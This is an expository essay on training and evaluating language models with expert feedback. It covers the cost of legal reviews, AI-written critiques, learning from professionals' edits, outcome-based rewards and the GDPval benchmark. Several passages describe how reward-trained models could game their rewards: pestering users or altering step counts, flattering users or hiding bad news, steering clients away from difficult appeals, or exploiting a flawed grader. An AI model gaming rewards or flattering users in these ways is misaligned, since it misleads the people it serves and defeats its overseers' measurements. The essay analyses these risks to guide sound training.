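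| Fine-tuned judge, about 80% | 7,500 | 1,875 | $264,000 |
| Updated prompts, up to 35% | 3,000 | 750 | $106,000 |

For the research plans, direct training took on the order of 100,000 reviews, so the fine-tuned judge would have needed roughly 10,000. At 15 minutes per review, that is 2,500 hours, but each review would probably take longer because the reviewer also has to read the proposal.

The third row amounts to about one working year for one lawyer, which a large AI company could afford but most law firms could not. Collecting the reviews would also interrupt training, since each update needs 1,500 of them, enough to keep ten lawyers busy for more than a 35-hour week. The lawyers would also apply different standards, whereas Ye and Benton had a single model write all the reviews.

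The last row may overstate the cost. Each rubric drew on only ten critiques, and most of the 3,000 reviews were used to compare rubrics and check for over-optimisation, for which a quick score would be enough. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that took this cheaper route, turning expert feedback into criteria for a model judge because it decided that relying only on experts would take too long and cost too much.

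### A model in the expert's place

The biggest limitation of these results is that no human expert took part. Opus also had an advantage over the tax lawyer, because the researchers had already written down part of the expert's standard. In a prompt that they also gave to the original judge, they told Opus what to value in a story, such as logical coherence and an absence of clichés. The lawyer would have to write down her standard herself.

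*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. Its system infers a rubric from margin comments on documents, then uses it to predict what a reviewer would say about a new passage. A model scored the predictions from 0 to 10. On seven tasks where the researchers had constructed the comments from existing rubrics, the inferred rubric raised the average score from 2.2 to 4.6. On comments from real reviews, it raised the score from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. The essay scores were already high, but the proposal scores had plenty of room to rise and still gained less than the variation between runs. Recovering a standard that was already written down looks much easier than recovering one from real reviewers' comments.

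Opus may also have been wrong about which research plans were good. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional designs even when the specific detail was the flaw. Ye and Benton asked for very specific plans, so Haiku could have earned some of its points by making plans look rigorous. However, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of research reports, and agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Ten pairs is a small test, but it suggests that a model may be of some use as a substitute for expert judges.

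Developers often test systems designed for experts without involving experts. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about clinical trials and has a page where clinicians can correct its answers. The controlled test of the system used 299 reference answers in place of clinicians' corrections.

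The closest test with trained human critics is *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers video captioning. More than 100 filmmakers and other video professionals helped define how to describe a shot. For each video, a model drafted a detailed caption, and a trained annotator wrote what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revised the caption, and if it was still wrong, the annotator rewrote the critique. After training on drafts, critiques and corrected captions for about 4,000 videos, an open model, Qwen3-VL, outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro at captioning. The gains depended on the critiques being accurate, complete and constructive.

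This procedure tests each comment immediately, because a vague comment doesn't fix the caption. The finance professionals in the Microsoft study had no such test, and their comments, often only a few words long, added little to their votes. The lawyer could do the same by asking for a revised memo after each comment and rewriting any comment that didn't produce the change she wanted. But the captions covered only what anyone can see on the screen, so a careful viewer could check them. Cen and colleagues also collected the critiques once, not repeatedly as their model improved.

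A critic also needs the facts of the case. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), where the critics were models, withholding information about what the task required lowered the trained models' success by 7.5% on average. Replacing detailed instructions on how to critique with minimal ones did much less harm. A developer should therefore give the lawyer the assessment letter before designing her feedback form.

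### When the expert cannot judge alone

The lawyer can find a missing deadline in a two-page memo. But if the model writes a 200-page opinion on restructuring a company with subsidiaries in six countries, she can't check all of it, and she doesn't know the law in most of those countries. A second model could write a critique of the opinion for her. For example, the opinion might rely on an exemption on page 140 that applies only to subsidiaries the client has owned for two years, when the client bought this one last spring. She might never have found that error herself, but with the critique she can confirm it in ten minutes.

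Experts working alone miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the experimenters had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could find some of the inserted flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters, but thought the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience. Some of the scientists accepted AI criticisms they weren't qualified to check. One who was not an expert in the analysis wrote that "this critique seems reasonable".

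A wrong critique can therefore persuade an expert too. The risk depends partly on what the expert sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd workers and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers' majority verdict 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, the workers were right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the workers' verdicts only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the workers the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When the workers also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the workers improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

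*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a similar result in a legal task. People had to identify which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, they were more accurate if it helped them weigh the options than if it gave a conventional explanation of its answer. The benefit was smaller when the AI's suggestion was far from correct.

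Checking an AI's answer can also make people trust it more when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from a version of GPT-4 and told them it was usually but not always right. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, first reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that people had probably done well because they had knowledge the model lacked. This is a reason to expect the tax lawyer to do better than these participants, at least on the parts of the opinion that concern her own country's law.

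Experts who read the same critique may also agree only because they read it. In a very small trial from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who used the same AI-written critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Asking each lawyer for her view before showing her the critique would at least record what she thought without it.

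Developers can measure how often experts accept bad critiques by planting some. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors where the judge reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something that was. They changed only 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right, so noticing an error often made no difference to the feedback. If the lawyer behaved similarly, she would be more likely to reject an invented problem with the exemption on page 140 than to notice that the critique had missed a real one.

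## Learning from experts' edits and from results at work

The tax lawyer's written reviews were expensive because she wrote them only for the developer. If her firm uses a model for first drafts, she will correct those drafts anyway before they go to clients, and the software can save both versions. Fifty lawyers who each edit one draft a day would produce 7,500 pairs of original and corrected drafts in 150 working days. At the earlier rates, 7,500 written reviews would cost about $264,000, but the firm already pays for the editing.

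A lawyer who edits a model's draft has the client's file open and is answerable for the result. If a bad memo leads the client to miss its chance to appeal, she may lose the client and face a negligence claim, while a contractor who picked the worse of two memos loses nothing. For this reason, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, expect edits to be of reasonable quality, whereas hired annotators' ratings usually need checking. Edits also stay relevant as the model changes because they correct its current drafts, and the same is true of feedback that a developer requests during training.

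Software that records an expert's edits shows what she changed but not why. She may delete a sentence because it is false, because the client asked her to, or because she dislikes long sentences.

### Imitating, preferring and counting edits

A developer can use the saved pairs in three ways. The simplest is imitation, which means fine-tuning the model on the edited memo as if the lawyer had written all of it.

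Preference training treats the edited memo as the winner of a comparison and the draft as the loser. Misra and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it maximises

log σ(β × [log(p(y′) / p₀(y′)) − log(p(y) / p₀(y))])

Here y is the draft, y′ is the edited version, p is the probability the model now gives a text, and p₀ is the probability it gave that text before training. The symbol σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β is again the strength of the penalty on drift. The result is high when the edited version has gained more probability than the draft.

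The remaining option is to train the model to write drafts that need less editing. The developer counts the fewest words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version, then divides by the draft's length. The developer trains a second model to predict this ratio for new drafts, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the drafts to keep the predicted ratio low.

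The best choice depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose the lawyer is in a hurry, so she adds the missing deadline but leaves a weak paragraph about costs. Imitation teaches the model to write the weak paragraph too, whereas preference training teaches it only that the memo is better with the deadline than without it, which is true.

Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to edit towards better text, and that any edit has at least a probability γ of producing the best possible response. Under these assumptions, a round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal. That is at most a fifth if γ is 0.8, but may be up to nine-tenths if γ is 0.1. A model trained to imitate the edited texts can't close this remaining gap with more data, because the texts themselves fall short of the ideal.

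Preference training has no such floor, but the pairs must cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already produces good responses fairly often.

The researchers tested imitation and preference training on summaries and emails. A language model played the user and had hidden preferences, such as for bullet points or a professional greeting, that varied with the subject. A thorough editor changed each draft to satisfy all of these preferences, while a partial editor satisfied only a random few. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, each model wrote 200 new drafts for a thorough editor. The table shows how much editing these drafts needed, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better.

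| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked far better with a thorough editor, as the theory predicts. The evidence that preference training is better with a partial editor is weaker. Preference training clearly did better on emails, but on summaries the imitation result varied widely between runs. When a different model acted as the editor at test time, the two methods scored almost the same on summaries, with 0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for preference training.

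Preference training also made summaries worse than no training when the editor was thorough. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. Combining the two objectives produced the best summaries by a wide margin, but for emails with a partial editor it did no better than no training.

The last row of the table describes a system that tries each trained model on live requests and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best option but always came close. A law firm could use such a system without knowing in advance how thoroughly its lawyers edit. Misra and colleagues didn't test training a model on the amount of editing because it was difficult to implement. No people took part in the experiment.

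### Edits that draw on facts the model never saw

Both methods treat the edited text as something the model should have written, but in medicine the model often couldn't have written it. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 de-identified appointments from more than 50 specialties. In each case, software had drafted a clinical note from a recording of the conversation, and a clinician had edited it. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. For example, the clinician might have observed something without saying it aloud, or spoken to a colleague afterwards.

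The 45.6% figure is a rough estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked a random 20 of those by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). With only 20 checks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 54%, or higher if the model missed some cases, but even 32% is too high for a developer to ignore.

Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways. An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content and non-clinical if it changes only the format or style. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded if not. An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits.

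Suppose a model uses hospital records to draft a 60-word discharge note for a patient with heart failure. The patient's doctor makes three edits. She corrects the daily dose of furosemide from 80 mg to 40 mg, the dose on the medication chart. She adds "Potassium was 4.1 this morning" because the laboratory has just phoned in the result. Then she turns the paragraph into bullet points.

| Edit | Class | Words changed | Could the model have got it right? |
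|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected dose | Clinical, grounded, global | 1 | Yes, from the chart |
| Result by telephone | Clinical, ungrounded, global | 5 | No |
| Bullet points | Non-clinical, personal | 20 | Only if it knew this doctor's taste |

A model that imitates the final note learns to check the dose, but it also learns to report a potassium result from that morning, which came from a phone call. When the model writes about the next patient, it has no such result, so it may invent one. Preference training has the same problem, because the preferred version is the one with the result.

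Counting changed words creates a different problem, because it ignores how serious each error is. The bullet points account for 20 of the 26 changed words and the dose for just one, though only the overdose could harm the patient. Counting words might also reward the model for guessing, because if most potassium results are normal, a draft that simply states a normal one will often need less editing. And if the doctor signs the draft without reading it, the count is zero and the note looks perfect.

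### Filtering the edits

The obvious remedy is to undo the telephone edit before training, and Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Since real edits aren't public, they built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Three small open models drafted the section on what happened during each patient's stay, for up to 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary the patient's own clinician had written. Although the edits were artificial, the facts they added came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

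GPT-5.5 also classified the edits, with access to the patient's earlier notes. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries, either with all edits kept or with some kinds of edit reversed. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training text | Clinician's points covered | Model's claims supported by the notes | Accuracy score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
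| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled the share of the clinician's points that the model covered, but it also raised the share of the model's claims with no support in the notes from a tenth to about a quarter. Removing the ungrounded edits kept almost all of the gain in coverage and reversed most of the increase in unsupported claims. With the other two models, training on all the edits also improved the match with clinicians' summaries but lowered accuracy.

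Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. In nine cases, they judged the summary from the model trained without ungrounded edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's. The sample is small, but the results agree with the automatic scores.

The filter worked even though it made many mistakes. Its labels for whether an edit was grounded matched clinicians' in only 75 to 80% of cases. Its labels for whether an edit was global or personal matched experts' on 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Some of the edits labeled "personal" were probably useful to everyone, which may explain why removing them as well made two of the models' summaries match clinicians' less closely.

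The simulated clinician was also more thorough than most real ones. Its edits lengthened the average Qwen draft from 107 words to 305, and few doctors would add that much to a note at the end of a shift. In Misra and colleagues' terms, this is a thorough editor, the kind that suits imitation. Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation on these thorough edits, so nobody yet knows how well the filter would work on the lighter edits of busy people, or with preference training.

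An edit that is useless for training can still show that the software needs another source of information. In the example, the developer could connect the laboratory's system or teach the model to leave a blank for the latest potassium result. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the holiday rental company Airbnb that asks customer-support staff directly what was missing. Staff also choose between suggested replies, record whether they used one and why, and check whether the retrieved information was relevant. This takes a few extra clicks and supplies some of the reasons that an edit leaves out. In a pilot with American staff, the helpfulness of the replies rose by 8.4% and staff used them 4.5% more often. The company also cut the time between rounds of retraining from months to weeks.

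### Teaching assistants who train a model while grading

Grading avoids most of the missing-information problem, because the student's answer and the reference solution are both written down. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech built a system for a large university probability course and used it in two terms, each with about 300 students (*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*). While marking an answer, teaching assistants saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model trained for the course, and could choose one, edit it or write their own. The system didn't affect students' grades.

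If an assistant picked a suggestion, it became the preferred response in a preference pair. If they edited one or wrote their own, their version was ranked above both suggestions. The researchers retrained the small model with DPO after each assignment, using an average of 1,408 examples, and used the new version to generate suggestions for the next assignment. Training took about seven hours on three graphics processors.

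Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared feedback on answers that the course model hadn't seen, without knowing which model wrote it. They preferred the course model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. The course model also scored higher for insight, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79. An earlier version, trained only to imitate past feedback, scored 2.82, so the preference data seems to have improved insight more than imitation did. GPT-4o first analysed the student's work for both models, so the comparison isn't strictly between a small model and a large one.

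These judges belonged to the same staff whose choices had trained the model, so their judgments are a fair test of whether it learned the course's standards, but they don't show that teachers elsewhere would agree. In everyday use, the assistants still wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of answers, excluding one assignment with a software fault. That share did not fall steadily from one assignment to the next, although the problems and the graders also changed.

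Training may have had a side effect. GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, scored the course model 0.99 out of 1 for positive tone, compared with 0.93 for the teachers, but 0.16 for suggesting improvements, compared with 0.32 for the teachers. The score for suggestions may be wrong, because the staff who preferred the model in the blind test had praised its practical suggestions. But if it is right, the model learned to encourage students more and to help them less. Woodrow and colleagues didn't measure whether the students learned more, which would have settled the question.

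### When the corrections stop

A system in daily use can also learn from experts' ordinary decisions. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes software that checks waybills, the documents that travel with shipped goods. The software suggests an answer for each case, and human auditors review every case. They already did this before the software was introduced, so their verdicts add no labelling cost. A human curator did most of the learning, studying cases and writing roughly nine layers of rules over 22 days. In a separate test, the researchers passed 13 to 20% of cases to Claude Opus 4.6, and accuracy fell on all three test sets. When experts' corrections follow a stable pattern, a person may be able to turn them into rules without training a model.

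Under the plan, cases in which the system is confident will skip human review as accuracy improves. This saves the auditors time, but they will no longer correct those cases. Suppose the memo-writing model has become confident about filing dates but still wrongly counts the thirty days from when the letter arrived. If lawyers no longer check its dates, their edits won't correct the mistake, and the firm will learn of it from a tribunal. Sending the lawyers a random sample of the confident cases would prevent this and take only a modest amount of their time.

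Even where people review everything, an unchanged draft is weak evidence that it was good. The auditors see the software's answer before giving their own, and people who see an AI's verdict tend to rely on it too much. A firm could measure this overreliance by planting errors in drafts, as with AI-written critiques, provided someone removes the errors before the memo goes out.

### Permission to learn from client work

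The lawyer's edits contain information about her client, the manufacturer. It shared its tax assessment with her to get advice, which doesn't mean it agreed to help train a model. A developer therefore needs the firm's permission, and the firm may need the client's. The lawyer also has an interest, since her corrections could teach a model to do part of her job.

Companies can remove names and other identifying details, as in the 30,000 medical notes, but those notes remain private to the companies and institutions involved. The researchers had to simulate edits on MIMIC-III to produce data that others could study, and even that database's licence limits who may use it and how. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check what a company claims to have learned from its customers' corrections.

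Removing details can also make an expert's edits less useful for training. The records in MIMIC-III have blanks in place of names and made-up dates, such as 20 June 2122, and the nurse practitioners had instructions to ignore the awkward results. But dates matter in a tax memo. The developer would have to move every date in the file by the same number of days, or the lawyer's correction of the deadline would look like an error. Even without a name, a memo about a small manufacturer with an unusual tax dispute and a nervous bank may identify the client.

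Keeping the trained model inside the firm only partly protects clients' confidentiality, because a model trained on one client's memos might repeat a detail in a memo for that client's competitor. Edits to layout and tone carry little of this risk, but the model also learns the least from them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy constraints and the small amount of user feedback among the difficulties with an assistant for more than 30,000 employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA. If privacy is an obstacle within one company, it will be a larger one when the files belong to clients.

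### Rewards from consequences

Experts who edit a piece of work are still judging it before they know how things turn out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter, David Silver and Richard Sutton call this "prejudgement" and want AI to learn from consequences instead. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

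Silver and Sutton's main argument is that a model trained on an expert's approval can't get past the expert's judgement. If she doesn't recognise a better strategy, she gives it a low score, and training makes the model less likely to use it. They would use "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the world after the model acts. A language tutor's reward could come from the student's exam results, and a health assistant's from the user's sleep and resting heart rate.

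People can still supply a grounded reward if they report what happened to them. Silver and Sutton consider a report from someone who has eaten a cake better evidence of its quality than an expert's opinion of the recipe. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's opinion of the memo is better evidence after the tribunal has ruled than on the day the memo arrives.

The argument is strongest where experts themselves have had poor feedback, as in the two law partners' dispute over whether memos should give clients flat instructions or balanced options. Records of what clients did after each kind of memo might settle the dispute, which more ratings from the partners can't do.

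Silver and Sutton's most impressive example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through practice. A program can check a formal proof immediately, so the example shows how far a model can go with a quick and reliable reward, but it doesn't show that professional work has such a reward.

Both men have since founded companies to build AI that learns from experience. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was raising around a billion dollars, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's company, Oak Lab.

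### Which result should count?

Silver and Sutton recognise that pursuing a single number, such as profit or heart rate, won't produce an AI that does what its users want. They propose a second network that chooses and combines measurements to suit each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. It adjusts its choice over time based on how satisfied the user reports being, so a little human feedback guides a great deal of independent learning.

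This doesn't solve the problem, because a network that chooses among rewards is useful only if some combination of them is safe to pursue hard, and Silver and Sutton don't show that one exists. A capable system rewarded for its user's step count might raise it by pestering the user instead of giving good advice, or by altering the count. Sleep and heart rate could be added to the reward, but none of these numbers measures whether the user would approve of the system's methods. User satisfaction isn't a reliable check either, because a system can raise it by hiding bad news or by flattery, as happened when OpenAI rewarded a model for users' thumbs-up clicks.

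*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post, broadly supports learning from experience but finds the proposal incomplete. The proposal leaves open which observations should become rewards, what should happen when two of them conflict, and how later evidence should change what the system has already learned. For the tax memo, the developer could reward the model when the client files on time, wins the appeal, pays less tax, spends less on lawyers or returns to the firm. A long appeal might save tax but still ruin the client if its bank withdrew a loan in the meantime. Somebody has to weigh the tax saving against the risk of losing the loan, which takes the kind of judgement that grounded rewards were supposed to replace.

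### Late, lucky and easy to game

Suppose the developer chooses winning the appeal as the result to train on. The tribunal may take many months to decide, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the memo. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, but the manufacturer receives only one memo and goes through only one appeal. The developer would have to compare results from different clients, whose cases differ in much more than the memo.

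Luck also makes the remaining difference hard to detect. Suppose clients who receive direct memos win 60% of their appeals, clients who receive balanced memos win 50%, and the memos cause the whole difference. If the firm compares one client from each group, both will win or both will lose half the time, so the comparison won't show which memo is better. The client with the direct memo will do better 30% of the time, and the client with the balanced memo 20% of the time. Two in five of the comparisons that produce a winner will therefore favour the worse memo. The firm would need about 390 appeals for each kind of memo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

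A missing deadline is much easier to learn from, because tribunals reject late appeals almost every time. But a tax lawyer can spot that error in minutes, before it harms anyone. Learning from results is fastest where mistakes have large, regular effects, but experts usually know about those mistakes already. Results could add most on questions such as tone, where experts lack good feedback, but the effects there are probably small, so the firm would need hundreds of cases to detect them.

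A model rewarded for the share of appeals it wins could also raise that share by discouraging difficult ones. Suppose a client disputes $200,000 of tax, an appeal would cost $20,000, and the chance of success is 40%. Appealing would gain the client $60,000 on average, but the model would do better by advising the client to give up, because the likely loss would lower its share of wins. Rewarding a model for the money its business plans raise has a similar weakness. That amount is known long before anyone can tell whether the business works, and the model would learn to persuade investors.

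Earlier results arrive sooner and are less noisy. The firm will know within nineteen days whether the client filed its appeal, and the memo has much more influence over that than over the tribunal's decision. However, a model rewarded for filings could earn a perfect score by telling every client to file, including those with hopeless cases. The closer the measured result is to the memo, the sooner the reward can be collected, but the more it leaves out of what the client wanted. A developer could limit the damage by having the lawyer compare a few of the latest memos with older ones, as with a rubric reward.

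Developers also don't have to reduce a result to a number. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that a failed software test shows only that something is wrong, while an error message may locate the fault and a colleague can explain it. A tribunal usually gives written reasons. A model that reads that the appeal was late because the thirty days ran from the date on the letter may learn more from that one case than from hundreds of wins and losses. Tribunals also often publish their decisions, so the developer can use them without opening the client's file.

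## Measuring model work against professionals

A developer that wants to know now whether its model writes good tax memos has to ask tax lawyers, because tribunals take months to rule on an appeal. It can give the model a task that a professional has already done, then have other professionals pick the better result without knowing which one the model produced. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval applies this method to a large part of office work.

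### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and mechanical engineering. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable the professional produced. Reviewers checked every task at least three times, partly to confirm that a colleague could complete it with the material provided.

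The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. The professionals estimated that the released tasks took nearly seven hours on average.

Each model attempted each released task three times. Three practitioners of the occupation then compared each attempt with the human deliverable, picked the better one or declared a tie, and wrote down their reasons. A comparison took over an hour on average. Nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks makes 1,980 per model. Even at one hour each, these would cost about $280,000 at the $141 hourly rate used earlier for lawyers, although graders can save time by ranking several models' work together. The deliverables had no labels, but some contained clues to their source. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

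In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Appearance affected the results. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work, mainly the formatting, removed them and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, although the prompt contained nothing about the professions.

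### Results since 2025

Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, published in December 2025, reported that expert human judges rated GPT-5.2 Thinking's work as good as or better than professionals' in 70.9% of comparisons.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins when ties weren't allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 61.0% |
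| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.6% |

The headline figure counts ties as successes. GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won only half the time, but it lost much less often than that, so by this test its work was better on average than the professionals'.

Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied against industry experts in roughly 74% of comparisons, in line with GPT-5.2 Pro's score. This is the latest figure that clearly comes from human graders. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% in March 2026, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% in April, with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI listed these scores alongside the earlier ones, so people probably graded them too, but it didn't identify the graders.

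OpenAI also designed GDPval, the test on which it reports its own models' success. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats the results as real evidence, but notes the conflict of interest and the limited agreement among graders.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

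agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

If one grader records a win and the other a tie, that counts as half an agreement. On this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

Two graders who chose at random and never declared ties would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' agreement was about 21 points above chance and the automated grader's about 16. The real margin over chance is smaller for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time, without opening the files, would agree 78% of the time.

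A simple model shows what the 5-point gap could mean. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, nobody declares a tie, and graders err independently. If an expert is right with probability a, two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If that equals 0.708, a is about 82%. The automated grader would then be right about 74% of the time, so it would make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert. In reality, some of the experts' "mistakes" will be legitimate differences in standards, like those among the three psychiatrists.

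A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a memo. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings. Grading mistakes also pull overall scores towards 50%. In the simple model, if GPT-5.2's work were really better 67% of the time, graders would judge it better about 61% of the time.

Small differences between models may be due to chance. With only 220 tasks, the standard error on a score near 84% could be as much as 2.5 points, which is larger than the 1.9-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

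Having three experts judge each comparison and taking the majority verdict would raise accuracy to about 92% in the simple model. Running the automated grader three times would help much less, because it would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

That is also why the small gap doesn't make the grader safe to train against. Suppose the grader is as accurate as an expert on nine comparisons in ten and always wrong on the tenth, in which a smooth memo that omits the filing deadline is compared with a clumsy memo that includes it. Its overall agreement with experts would still be about 66%, which looks like a small loss of accuracy in a test. During training, though, the model would learn to write smooth memos without deadlines, and soon the grader would get most comparisons wrong.

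The GDPval grader has at least one systematic error. It agreed less closely with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour writing like their own. If OpenAI used the grader as a reward, the grader would have to score this kind of work.

### Scores from model judges

Model judges have become common anyway because expert grading is expensive. For GDPval-AA, the testing company Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but has a panel of model judges compare the models' work, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores on this version and gave no new human-graded result.

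Other results are reported under the GDPval name. *RRSI* (2026) reports a win rate against human experts on 185 tasks, but three models decide who wins. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports a rubric score on 201 tasks, which doesn't compare the model's work with a professional's. A model could therefore have several GDPval scores that can't be compared with each other.

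Different judges can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.7 on GDPval, but Opus led on GDPval-AA by 1,753 points to 1,674, according to *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, a LessWrong post. The judges may not be the only reason, since the software a model uses to do the tasks also affects its results.

GDPval-AA's points are Elo ratings, which chess players also use. They work like Bradley-Terry rewards on a different scale:

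P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

According to the wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru, the human experts' work scores about 1,000 points in the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026. If that is right, OpenAI's July table can be roughly compared with its April results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494 in the July table, so the model judges should prefer their work to the experts' about 45% and 94% of the time. In OpenAI's April results, the two models won or tied 67.3% and 84.9% of the time. The judges therefore seem to find a larger gap between the two models. This may be partly because model judges are more consistent than people, which produces more extreme scores even if they are no more accurate.

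A single overall preference can also hide a change in substance. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2. Astra scored about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, a test built around multi-week projects with thousands of source files. AA-Briefcase grades analysis and presentation separately, and Astra's analysis had improved while its presentation had got worse. A tax lawyer would probably prefer work with better analysis even if it was presented less well, but a judge that gives only one overall verdict might not.

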